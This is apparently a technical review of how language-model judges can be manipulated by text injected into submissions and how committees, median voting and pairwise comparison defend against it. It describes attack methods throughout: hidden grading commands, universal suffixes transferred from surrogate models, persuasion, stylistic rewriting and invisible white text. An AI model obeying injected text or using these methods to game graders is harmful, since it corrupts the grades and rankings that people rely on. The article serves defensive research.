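# Defending language-model judges against injected text: committees, pairwise comparison and what they guarantee

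## How a language-model judge works and how a submission can manipulate it

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or rank texts. Such judges mark written exams, rank the answers of competing chatbots and help review scientific papers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

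An injection is text that an author places in a submission to change the judge's verdict without improving the work, such as a note asking for full marks. A human examiner will ignore the note or take marks off, but a language model may act on it. Two common recommendations for defending a judge are to have a committee of several different models vote, and to have the judge compare texts instead of scoring them one at a time. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) recommended both in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

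### What the judge receives

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the set of n texts being judged, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps worked examples), P_θ is the model with parameters θ, and R is the result. The judge assesses a single text when n = 1, compares two when n = 2, and ranks a list when n is larger.

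The notation keeps X and C apart, but in a working system both reach the model as one run of text. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) breaks nine common judge prompts into six kinds of component: a role for the model (such as "impartial judge"), the instruction to score or compare, a request that the model first write its own answer, the criteria, a demand for an explanation, and the output format. All nine contain the instruction, but only five spell out any criteria. The submission is inserted among these parts, usually with its start and end marked only by more text in the prompt.

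A language model does not separate commands from data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can send commands and data separately so that the database never executes the data, whatever it contains. In his example, a recruiter uses a judge to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the judge to approve it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a passage by how it sounds, even where the prompt labels it differently.

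Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. The test in *ASIDE* (2025) uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenters insert an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part, and a model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. A judge's job is arguably harder, since it has to read the submission closely and let the content affect its output. An essay may also contain innocent imperatives.

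### Absolute scoring

In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge sees one text and gives it a grade. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, distinguish two ways of reading off that grade. One takes the number the model writes. The other looks at the probability P(k) that the model assigns to each possible grade k and computes the expected grade:

ŝ = Σ k · P(k)

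Suppose a judge grading on a 1-to-5 scale assigns probability 0.1 to a 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4. The expected grade is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. If an injection moves 0.1 of probability from 3 to 4, the expected grade rises to 3.3, but the most likely written grade is still 3. The expected grade therefore reflects manipulation that the written grade would miss. Whether a shift this small matters depends on what the grade is used for.

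Absolute scoring needs only one call to the model per text. Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences between texts and that scores may shift when the operator changes the judge model.

### Pairwise comparison and the order problem

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. The order of the texts affects the verdict, which is called position bias. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of another model, Vicuna-13B. They told the judge not to let the order affect its verdict, but swapping the answers changed the result on 66 questions. With GPT-4 as judge, the result changed on 37 questions, but on only 4 when Vicuna-13B was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B, so position bias affects verdicts most when the texts are close in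 quality.

Newer models still show position bias, to very different degrees. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the source article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows almost no position bias, while Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly favours the second position. Of Claude-Haiku-4.5's 908 order-dependent results, 794 went to the second text in both orders and one went to the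 first in both orders.

The standard remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and average. Write F(x_i, x_j) for the probability the judge assigns to "the first text is better" when x_i comes first. Raina and colleagues define the corrected probability that x_i beats x_j as

p_ij = ½ [ F(x_i, x_j) + 1 − F(x_j, x_i) ]

To see why this works, suppose a judge without position bias would choose x_i over x_j with probability q, and that the bias adds b to the probability of choosing whichever text comes first. Then F(x_i, x_j) = q + b and F(x_j, x_i) = (1 − q) + b. Substituting these into the formula cancels b and gives p_ij = q. The cancellation is exact only if b is the same in both orders, which may not be true of real judges.

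Now suppose that x_i contains an injection that adds a bonus a. The bonus follows the text when the order is swapped, so F(x_i, x_j) becomes q + a, F(x_j, x_i) becomes 1 − q − a, and the average over the two orders is q + a. Swapping therefore removes only errors tied to a slot, not those tied to a text. Any protection that pairwise comparison gives against injections must come from something else, presumably the presence of an honest rival text in the same prompt.

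Averaging over both orders also cannot recover information that the judge never supplied. A judge that always picks the first slot gets p = ½ for every pair, which favors neither text but doesn't show which is better. Zheng and colleagues preferred a stricter rule, under which a text wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" and made it reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

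To rank a whole class, Raina and colleagues average each text's p over the other texts. The number of calls grows with the square of the class size. Thirty essays make 435 pairs, which take 870 calls to judge in both orders, compared with 30 calls for absolute scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that absolute scoring against a rubric also has position bias, because the order of the score options and of the criteria shifts the grade.

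### Committees

A committee is several judge models whose verdicts the operator combines. The operator usually takes a majority vote when the judges choose between two texts, and the mean or the median (the middle value once the grades are in order) when they give grades. Suppose five judges give an essay 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. The mean and the median are both 6. If an injection makes one of the judges who gave a 6 give a 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.8 and the median stays at 6.

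Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of three, five and seven models. The committees used a majority vote for verdicts and the median for scores, and at least 60% of the members had to agree. For a two-way verdict, the 60% requirement makes a difference only with seven judges, where five votes are needed instead of four. With three or five judges, any majority already reaches 60%.

### Who the attacker is

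Maloyan and Namiot distinguish two kinds of attacker that, they say, earlier work often conflated. In a content-author attack, the attacker submits a text for judgement and controls only that text. In a system-prompt attack, the attacker can alter the judge's own instructions. The second attacker is much stronger, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also found. Committees and pairwise comparison are meant to defend against content authors, and they offer little protection against someone who can rewrite every judge's instructions.

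Li and colleagues specify that a content author cannot change the judge's prompt or parameters, tamper with data on its way to the judge, or read the competing texts in a comparison. They also point out that ordinary security tools do not stop this attack. A digital signature proves that a submission came from its author, but here the author is the attacker. Exam answers, comments in source code and entries in model rankings can all come from such an attacker. So can grant applications, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats as documents under an adversary's control.

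### Four types of injection

In the simplest attack, a submission's author writes a command telling the judge what grade to give or which text to choose, and may hide it from human readers. The author can also pretend that the judging is already over or imitate the judge's own reasoning. A person can write any of these by hand without access to the judge, and a reader who sees one will recognize it immediately.

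Text can manipulate a judge without containing a request. Raina and colleagues showed that a computer search can find a short universal phrase, a few words that raise the grade of almost any text when added to the end. An attacker needs to find the phrase only once, and can do so without the real judge. Raina and colleagues searched on a small open model, called a surrogate, and then tried the phrase on larger models. Researchers call it transfer when an attack developed on one model also works on another.

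Machine-optimised suffixes, like universal phrases, are found by search, so the two categories are not sharply separated. They differ mostly in how widely they apply. A universal phrase is meant to work in any essay, whereas *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) optimises a sequence for one question of the attacker's choice, so that the judge selects the text containing it whatever the other candidates are.

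A submission can also manipulate a judge through style, without giving it a command. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added seven kinds of persuasion to wrong solutions of maths problems, including flattery, pity, appeals to authority and appeals to the judge's earlier verdicts, and the grades tended to go up. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites an answer in different styles, without changing its meaning or adding any appeal to the judge, and uses the resulting scores to favour the changes that worked. Length alone can have a large effect. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before they equalised the lengths and 57% afterwards, though some of those longer summaries may have been better.

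This last type, stylistic editing, is a borderline case of injection because careful writers also revise for style, and a clearer essay deserves a better grade. The edits count as manipulation only if they don't improve the work, which someone has to establish separately. They are also the hardest type to filter because they contain no commands for a filter to detect.

### What counts as success

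Studies of these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the verdict, but they disagree on what counts as a change. In an invented example, a judge grades five essays without an injection and gives them 8.2, 7.4, 5.7, 5.4 and 5.1 out of 10. An injection in the lowest-graded essay raises its grade from 5.1 to 6.1. In pairwise comparison, the injection raises that essay's chance of beating the 7.4 essay from 0.20 to 0.35, and of beating the 5.7 essay from 0.44 to 0.56.

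| Measure | Who uses it | Result for the invented essay |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises by any amount | Yang and colleagues | Success |
| Score moves by at least two points | Maloyan and Namiot, for grades | Failure |
| Winner of a comparison changes | Maloyan and Namiot, for comparisons | Failure against the 7.4 essay, success against the 5.7 essay |
| Rank changes | Raina and colleagues, as an average over many texts | Fifth place to third |

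The measures differ in more than strictness. If the injection had raised the grade from 5.1 to 7.3 in a class where everyone else scored above 8, the attack would have passed the two-point test, but the submission would still have ranked last. The choice of opponent matters just as much. Li and colleagues compare a deliberately poor answer with a good reference answer, and that result is harder to overturn than one between near equals.

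For comparisons, their formulas also count an attack as successful in every answer order where the judge fails to pick the reference answer. A judge that always picks the first answer fails in one of the two orders, so it shows a 50% "success rate" without any attack. For single grades, the formulas subtract any change in the text's quality from the change in its score. This sensibly gives an attack no credit for improving the work, but it also counts an injection as successful if it damages the text and leaves the grade unchanged. Comparing success rates across studies therefore requires checking how each study defines success, and preferably its rate without an attack.

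### Measured reductions, guarantees and adaptive attackers

The support for a defence can be a measured reduction in successful attacks or a certified guarantee. A measured reduction means that researchers tried certain attacks with and without the defence, and fewer succeeded with it. A certified guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. For example, if all five members of a committee would choose text A without an attack, and an attacker can sway at most two of them, a majority vote returns A whatever words the attacker uses. The proof doesn't cover attacks that sway three or more judges, and experiments are needed to find out whether real injections can do that.

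A measured reduction in successful attacks applies to the attacks tested and others like them. If 50 attacks drawn at random from a pool all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate for that pool is below about 6%. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who explain how they reduce the risk.

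An adaptive attacker knows the defence and searches for text that defeats it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only tests against such attackers are very informative about a defence. They broke all twelve defences they examined, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They distinguish between attackers who can see the model's inner workings, those who can see only the probabilities of its outputs, and those who can see only the outputs themselves. In all three cases they assume the attacker has ample computing power, so that the results reflect the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limited resources.

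How well an attack on a judge works depends a good deal on how often the attacker can try. Yang and colleagues allowed their attacker 25 interactions with the judge per answer. A student taking an exam gets one submission and may never learn the score, but can still practise on a freely available model and hope that the attack also works on the real judge.

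## What the theory of voting and robust averaging promises

The usual argument for committees dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of moderately reliable voters can be much more reliable than any one of them. The argument for taking a median comes from robust statistics, a later field that studies how to average measurements when a few are badly wrong. Both theories are sound, but their best-known guarantees assume that voters make errors independently or that only a minority of them make errors.

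### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, the theorem has two conditions. Competence means that each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than ½. Independence means that whether one voter is right has no bearing on the chance that another is right. If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows through the odd numbers, and it approaches 1. For an odd number N of voters, that chance is

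P = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. With p = 0.75, one voter is right 75% of the time, a majority of three 84% and a majority of seven 93%.

Competence here means accuracy on whatever texts the voters are given. A judge could grade 90% of ordinary essays correctly and still obey every injected instruction, so a high p on ordinary essays is no evidence that it resists attack. The thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses Condorcet's theorem to explain why committees are accurate, but notes that accuracy alone does not make them robust.

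### Turning the theorem round

An injection steers a judge when it makes the judge return the verdict the attacker wants. To apply the formula to attacks, we replace p with q, the probability that an injection steers any given judge. The formula then gives the probability that the injection steers a majority.

With seven independent judges and q = 0.25, the attacker wins a majority of four or more in about 7% of attempts, compared with 25% against a single judge. At q = 0.6 the attacker wins the majority about 71% of the time, so a single judge would be safer. Once q passes ½, Condorcet's theorem implies that every pair of judges added makes the attack more likely to succeed. The thesis reports an attack with such a rate, which succeeded in 73.8% of attempts against a single small model, Gemma-3-4B.

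Voting can also do harm when injections steer every judge less than half the time, if the judges differ in strength. Suppose an injection steers one judge 10% of the time and each of two weaker judges 40% of the time. The attacker wins a majority vote of the three in about 21% of attempts, about twice the rate for the strong judge alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the general problem: adding less competent voters lowers the group's average competence but also gives it the benefit of greater size, and either effect can be larger. An operator who adds cheap models to a good one for diversity runs this risk.

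The 7% is also a rate per attempt. An attacker who can try ten different injections and see the results has about a 52% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The thesis deals with repeated attempts by setting a stricter condition, which covers every version of a text within a stated number of edits of the original. If the same majority of judges gives the same verdict on all those versions, the committee's verdict cannot change.

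The judges in that majority, however, have to agree with one another. If four of seven judges are unshakeable but two always vote for A and two for B, the other three still decide the result. The theorem also does not show how to find judges that resist every attack within the limit, which is a much stronger requirement than resisting one attack. Finally, the thesis classes prompt injection as a non-localised attack, so its strict bounds on vulnerability, which cover small edits, do not apply.

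### One text, many readers

The 7% figure assumes that the judges' votes are independent. Operators normally run each judge in a separate call so that no judge sees another's verdict, but this doesn't make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about secret ballots. Voters who never influence one another can still be wrong together because of a common influence, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. Judges on a committee all read the same submission, and models trained on similar data may also interpret it in similar ways. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters.

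Suppose the judges in the example also share a common cause of failure, so that 15% of injections steer every judge at once, while the rate per judge stays at 25%. The other 85% of injections must then steer each judge about 11.8% of the time, because 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.118 ≈ 0.25. These weaker injections steer at least four of the seven independent judges only about 0.5% of the time. The committee's total failure rate is therefore 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.005, or about 15.4%.

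| Number of judges | q = 25%, independent | q = 60%, independent | q = 25%, with 15% of injections steering every judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 64.8% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 68.3% | 16.2% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 15.4% |
| Very many | near 0% | near 100% | 15% |

Adding more judges never brings the last column below 15%. An operator who measured only the rate per judge could not tell the first case from the third, because both start at 25%.

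In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) model jurors who independently interpret the same evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, adding jurors will not correct for this misleading evidence.

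The hair in Dietrich and List's example would mislead even an ideal juror, whereas an ideal reader would recognise an injection and ignore it. Actual judges, however, may follow the injection more often than not. A later theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia allows for this by letting voters' competence vary with the circumstances and sometimes drop below ½. For a given injection, this means that a large committee of similar judges will almost certainly return whichever verdict each of them favours more than half the time. The committee's failure rate therefore approaches the share of injections that steer a typical judge more than half the time, which cannot be determined from the average failure rate per judge.

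*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out a smoother case, in which a shared factor makes some inputs harder for every model. If each model errs with probability q, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shared factor. For q = 0.25 the limit is about 7% when ρ = 0.2 and 17% when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 1 it is 25%, and the committee is no better than one judge.

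These limits are all averages over a pool of injections, but an attacker need not choose from the pool at random. An attacker who can work out which injections belong to the 15% will use only those and win nearly every time. The theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia assumes that circumstances favour the truth at least as often as they mislead. That may be reasonable for witnesses or the weather, but it is a poor assumption when the author of the text chooses the circumstances.

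A common cause also changes what an operator can infer from agreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. If the injection steers each judge independently, that hardly matters. With seven judges and q = 0.25, unanimous votes in which the injection steered no one outnumber those in which it steered all seven by 2,187 to 1. In the example with the common cause, the injection steered every judge in about 30% of the unanimous votes on attacked texts.

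Disagreement is also a weak warning sign, because honest panels often split. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost always right. They suggest comparing the observed dissent with the amount expected from independent advisers. If there is too little, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, the panel's members are probably not independent. This comparison could reveal a problem with the committee as a whole, but not identify which submission contains an injection.

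### Medians and breakdown points

A median of grades limits the effect of steered judges only while they are a minority. Suppose seven judges give grades of 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 10 and 10, and an injection caused the two 10s. The mean is 6.4 and the median is 5. If the injection also steers one of the judges who gave a 5 to a 10, the median rises to 6, which is still a grade an honest judge gave. If it steers another of them, the median jumps to 10 while the mean is 7.9, so the median becomes the worse choice.

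Statisticians call this tipping point the breakdown point. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines it as the smallest fraction of the scores that someone must replace to push the combined result arbitrarily far. For the mean of N scores it is 1/N, because one extreme score is enough. For the median of an odd number of scores it is just over half, or four out of seven here. No method can do better if adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to its result.

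A 1-to-10 scale already limits how far a grade can move, so the useful guarantee is that the median stays between the lowest and highest honest grades if an injection steers fewer than half of the judges. That range can still be wide. For example, if seven honest judges would give an essay 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the median is 6. An injection that steers only the two harshest judges to a 10 raises it to 8. In a class where ranks depend on half a point, the median may be too inaccurate even when well under half of the judges are steered.

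The median also doesn't protect against a small shift that affects every judge. If an injection adds one point to every grade, no judge stands out and the median rises by one point. Flattery and stylistic editing might well raise many judges' grades slightly in this way.

The most serious difficulty is that the median's guarantee assumes the attacker influences fewer than half of the judges, and nothing about a committee ensures this. The assumption was usually plausible in the settings where engineers first used such guarantees, because an attacker who wanted to control four of seven computers, for example, had to break into four computers. But all the judges on a committee read the same injected text, so reaching seven takes the attacker no more effort than reaching one. How many judges the injection steers depends on how the models respond to it, which the operator can measure for known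 attacks but cannot limit.

### RoPoLL

RoPoLL is a recent attempt to bring robust averaging to committees, from three researchers at Amazon Web Services. It modifies an earlier method, the Panel of LLM Evaluators, which takes the mean of the judges' scores. In two of the three benchmarks that Acharya and colleagues use, each judge grades an answer on four or five attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, so its verdict is a point in a space of four or five dimensions. RoPoLL combines the points by finding their geometric median, the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

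ŷ = argmin over z of Σ ‖z − ŷ_i‖

With a single attribute, this is the ordinary median. With several, the algorithm starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. A judge far from the rest ends up with little weight. This can happen even when the judge's scores are ordinary individually but strange in combination. If the other judges cluster around 2.5 on both of two attributes, a judge who gives 0 and 5 is far from them, though each score is within the scale.

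The theory assumes a form of corruption called Huber contamination. Judge i returns an arbitrary score with probability α_i, and otherwise returns an honest score whose errors average to zero. Each judge is corrupted independently, and the average of the α_i must be below ½. The model suits accidental faults, such as the common one in which the software cannot read a reply and records it as zeros. This happened to 0.59% of replies on one benchmark and 3.38% on another, where the rate for the smallest judge was 33%.

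Acharya and colleagues prove that under this model the mean's bias has no upper limit, however many judges there are. The proof assumes that a faulty judge's score can be arbitrarily far from the true grade, which a fixed grading scale rules out. If the true grade is 5, the top grade is 10 and each judge is faulty 30% of the time, the mean's bias is at most 1.5 points, which is still a large error for a grade.

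In the experiments, 13 open-weight models scored answers from three benchmarks, and the researchers grouped the models into committees of three. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the scores with false ones. When they replaced 30% with random extreme scores, a committee with 38 billion parameters in total had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median sacrificed little accuracy, with an error at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

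RoPoLL beat the mean most dramatically when the false scores came from a distribution with very large outliers. On one benchmark, at a 40% corruption rate, the mean's error reached about 4,951, against 9.2 for RoPoLL. This result is less useful because the benchmark's scale runs from 0 to 4, so a simple check for impossible grades would have removed nearly all of the false scores. The ordinary median, applied to each attribute separately, did about as well as RoPoLL except against these outliers. When the false scores were all zeros or the reverse of the truth, RoPoLL and the mean differed little.

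None of this covers a single injected text shown to all the judges. The researchers changed the scores after the judges had read the texts, and they drew the corruption separately for each judge. Even with independent corruption, a 30% rate corrupts at least two of three judges in about 22% of cases, by the same arithmetic as for votes. If an injection steers all three judges to the same false scores, the geometric median equals those false scores. The condition that α stay below ½ does not rule this out. If 15% of texts contain an injection that steers every judge, the average corruption rate is 15%, but the attacker controls the result for all of those texts.

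Acharya and colleagues do extend their theorem to correlated judges, but the extension gives no protection at the correlations they measured. It guarantees the error bound with a probability of at least

1 − 1 / (β² · N_eff), where N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between the events that different judges land close to the truth, N_eff is the number of independent judges to which the committee is equivalent, and β is a margin that must be less than ½. Since β² is less than ¼, the formula gives a positive probability only if N_eff is greater than 4. The paper reports values of γ between 0.45 and 0.53, which make three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Adding judges could not raise N_eff above 4, because it can never exceed 1/γ, which is about 2.2 at the lowest measured γ. The paper describes the guarantee as non-trivial at these values, but the formula yields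 a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The experiments suggest that RoPoLL may still work well in practice against accidental faults.

### Splitting the input so that an attack reaches few voters

Some defences give each voter different material to enforce a limit on how many voters an attacker can reach. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used this idea against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to a classifier's training data. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule, which *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes as a hash function, assigns each example to one part according to its content, so one added example can affect only one classifier.

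The guarantee comes from counting votes. Suppose 100 classifiers vote 60 to 40 for the correct label. Each added example can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Nine added examples, whatever they contain, leave the correct label ahead by at least 51 to 49, and a tenth could produce a tie. Using this method, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

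*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies the same principle to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its method, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers, so a few corrupted passages can affect only a few of the answers. This could protect a judge that looks up reference material, such as one that checks facts against web pages, if an attacker has planted text on one of the pages.

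The submission itself is harder to protect, because its author usually wrote all of it. An operator could give each of seven judges one page of a seven-page essay so that a single injection reaches only one judge, but the author can put an injection on every page. The guarantees for training data and retrieved passages hold only up to a stated number of corrupted items, and nothing stops an essay's sole author from corrupting more pages than that.

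Splitting would work better for submissions that several people wrote independently. Suppose an application includes five reference letters and a judge grades each in a separate call. A dishonest referee controls only one of the five grades, and the median stays within the range of the honest grades unless at least three referees cheat. This holds only if the applicant cannot write or alter the letters. Product reviews are similar, although one person may be able to post many of them.

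The parts must also make sense on their own. A judge that sees only page four cannot check whether the conclusion follows from the introduction. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) relaxes the strict separation by letting each part of the training data contribute to several classifiers and counting how many an attacker can reach. For the essay, each judge might read two neighbouring pages, with the last page paired with the first. This gives each judge more context but weakens the protection somewhat. An injection on one page would reach two of the seven judges, and injections on two non-neighbouring pages could reach four, which is a majority. Without the overlap, the attacker would need injections on four pages to reach a majority.

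An exam with separate questions is easier to divide. If a judge marks each answer in its own call, an injection in one answer can raise only that answer's marks, though the student can still put an injection in every answer.

Operators could also divide a committee by input format. An injection in white type on a white background reaches a judge that reads text extracted from the file, but a judge that reads an image of the page would probably not see it. If four of seven judges read only images, invisible text alone should not win a majority. An author could get round this by making the injection visible, but a human reader might then notice it.

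## Experiments that compare absolute scoring with pairwise comparison

The recommendation to use pairwise comparison rests on experiments, since no theorem shows that a judge comparing two texts is harder to manipulate than a judge grading one. In the main experiment, Raina and colleagues searched for universal attack phrases and found that they worked far better against absolute scoring than against comparison. Later experiments used other attacks and other measures of success, and in some of them comparison was more vulnerable than absolute scoring.

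### The experiment behind the recommendation

Raina and colleagues used two collections of machine-written texts. SummEval has 100 news passages with 16 summaries of each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six candidate replies to each. They directly attacked Flan-T5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, as the judge. Under absolute scoring, they took the judge's expected grade for each text on a 1-to-5 scale. Under pairwise comparison, the judge compared every pair in both orders, and they ranked the texts by average win probability. Both protocols produce a ranking, so the same measure of success can be used for both.

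The attack was a phrase of one to four words at the end of a text. The researchers searched for a separate phrase for each protocol, so comparison faced phrases designed to beat comparison. Each search used only a fifth of the passages and two texts from each, which makes 40 summaries or 24 replies. The researchers tested the phrases on the other four fifths. They added the phrase δ to one text at a time, left its rivals alone, and averaged the ranks that resulted:

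r̄(δ) = (1/NM) Σ_m Σ_n r_n^(m)(δ)

Here M is the number of passages, N is the number of texts on each passage, and r_n^(m)(δ) is the rank of text n on passage m when only that text contains the phrase. The average rank is 1 if the phrase always puts its text first. If the phrase has no effect, the average stays in the middle of the range, at 8.50 for 16 summaries and 3.50 for six replies.

The table shows how the four-word phrases affected Flan-T5-xl. Consistency means that a summary agrees with its article, and continuity means that a reply follows from the conversation.

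| Texts and quality judged | Mean grade, absolute scoring | Average rank, absolute scoring | Mean win probability, comparison | Average rank, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 8.50 → 1.03 | 50.0% → 51.3% | 8.50 → 7.96 |
| SummEval, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 8.50 → 1.71 | 50.0% → 57.1% | 8.50 → 6.32 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 3.50 → 1.07 | 50.0% → 53.9% | 3.50 → 3.16 |
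| TopicalChat, continuity | unclear | unclear | 50.0% → 54.1% | 3.50 → 3.12 |

Ranks out of 16 or 6 are easier to compare when converted to the share of rivals that the attacked text beats, (N − r̄)/(N − 1). Under absolute scoring, the attacked texts in the first three rows beat between 95% and almost 100% of their rivals. Under pairwise comparison, they beat between 54% and 65%, while a text without the attack phrase would beat 50%.

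The last row has a gap because the paper prints identical figures for Flan-T5-xl and GPT-3.5 in that setting, so one set must be a copying error. The figures probably belong to GPT-3.5, because they are all rounded multiples of 1/48, as averages of whole-number grades over the 48 test conversations would be. GPT-3.5 gave whole-number grades, whereas the researchers calculated fractional ones for Flan-T5-xl.

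The three-word phrase worked better against comparison than the four-word phrase. On overall summary quality, the average rank was 7.48 with one word, 9.75 with two, 6.97 with three and 7.96 with four. An attacker who stopped at three words would have beaten about 60% of rivals. The two-word phrase hurt the summaries that carried it. This suggests that the search, which used so few examples, found phrases that suited those examples but did not generalise well.

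### How far the result reaches

Part of the gap could come from Flan-T5-xl being a poor grader of summaries. Raina and colleagues measured how well its rankings matched human ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For overall summary quality, the correlation was 0.55 for comparison and 0.25 for absolute scoring. A judge that grades poorly may be easier to manipulate. TopicalChat is a fairer test because the correlations for overall quality were nearly equal there, at 0.39 and 0.36. The attack still brought the average rank to 1.07 under absolute scoring but only to 3.16 under comparison, so poor grading cannot explain the whole difference.

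Closely spaced grades also made absolute scoring look worse on the rank measure. Before the attack, the 16 systems that wrote the summaries had average overall grades between 3.61 and 3.79, so a small increase can move a text past most of the others. On consistency, a rise of less than half a point was enough for an average rank of 1.71. But the close spacing does not explain why the overall grade rose by a full point, almost to the top of the scale.

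Absolute scoring is not always this fragile. Raina and colleagues ran the same kind of search against UniEval, a model trained specifically to score summaries. The four-word phrases worsened the attacked summaries' average rank on overall quality (to 11.90), coherence (12.35) and consistency (9.75), and improved it only on fluency (7.26). UniEval grades one summary at a time, yet it resisted the search about as well as Flan-T5-xl did in pairwise comparison. How a model was trained can therefore matter as much as whether it scores summaries or compares them.

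A failed search is also weak evidence that no effective phrase exists. The researchers tried a second method, which used the model's gradients to improve the phrases they already had. It made almost no difference against pairwise comparison, moving the average rank from 7.96 to 7.88 on SummEval and from 3.16 to 3.18 on TopicalChat. It made the phrases for absolute scoring worse, moving the average rank from 1.03 to 2.42 on SummEval and from 1.07 to 3.56 on TopicalChat. Because the method weakened attacks that were already nearly perfect, its failure against comparison is little evidence of how strong such attacks could be. Shi and colleagues later had far more success with attacks optimised for judges that choose between texts.

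### Transfer to other judges

Raina and colleagues tested whether the phrases from Flan-T5-xl transferred to three larger models under absolute scoring. The table gives the average rank with four-word phrases, except where marked.

| Judge | SummEval, overall | SummEval, consistency | TopicalChat, overall | TopicalChat, continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.50 | 8.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.30 | 7.82 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
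| Mistral-7B | 10.46 | 10.07 | 2.98 | 1.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.48 | 7.63 (one word) | 3.79 | 1.86 |

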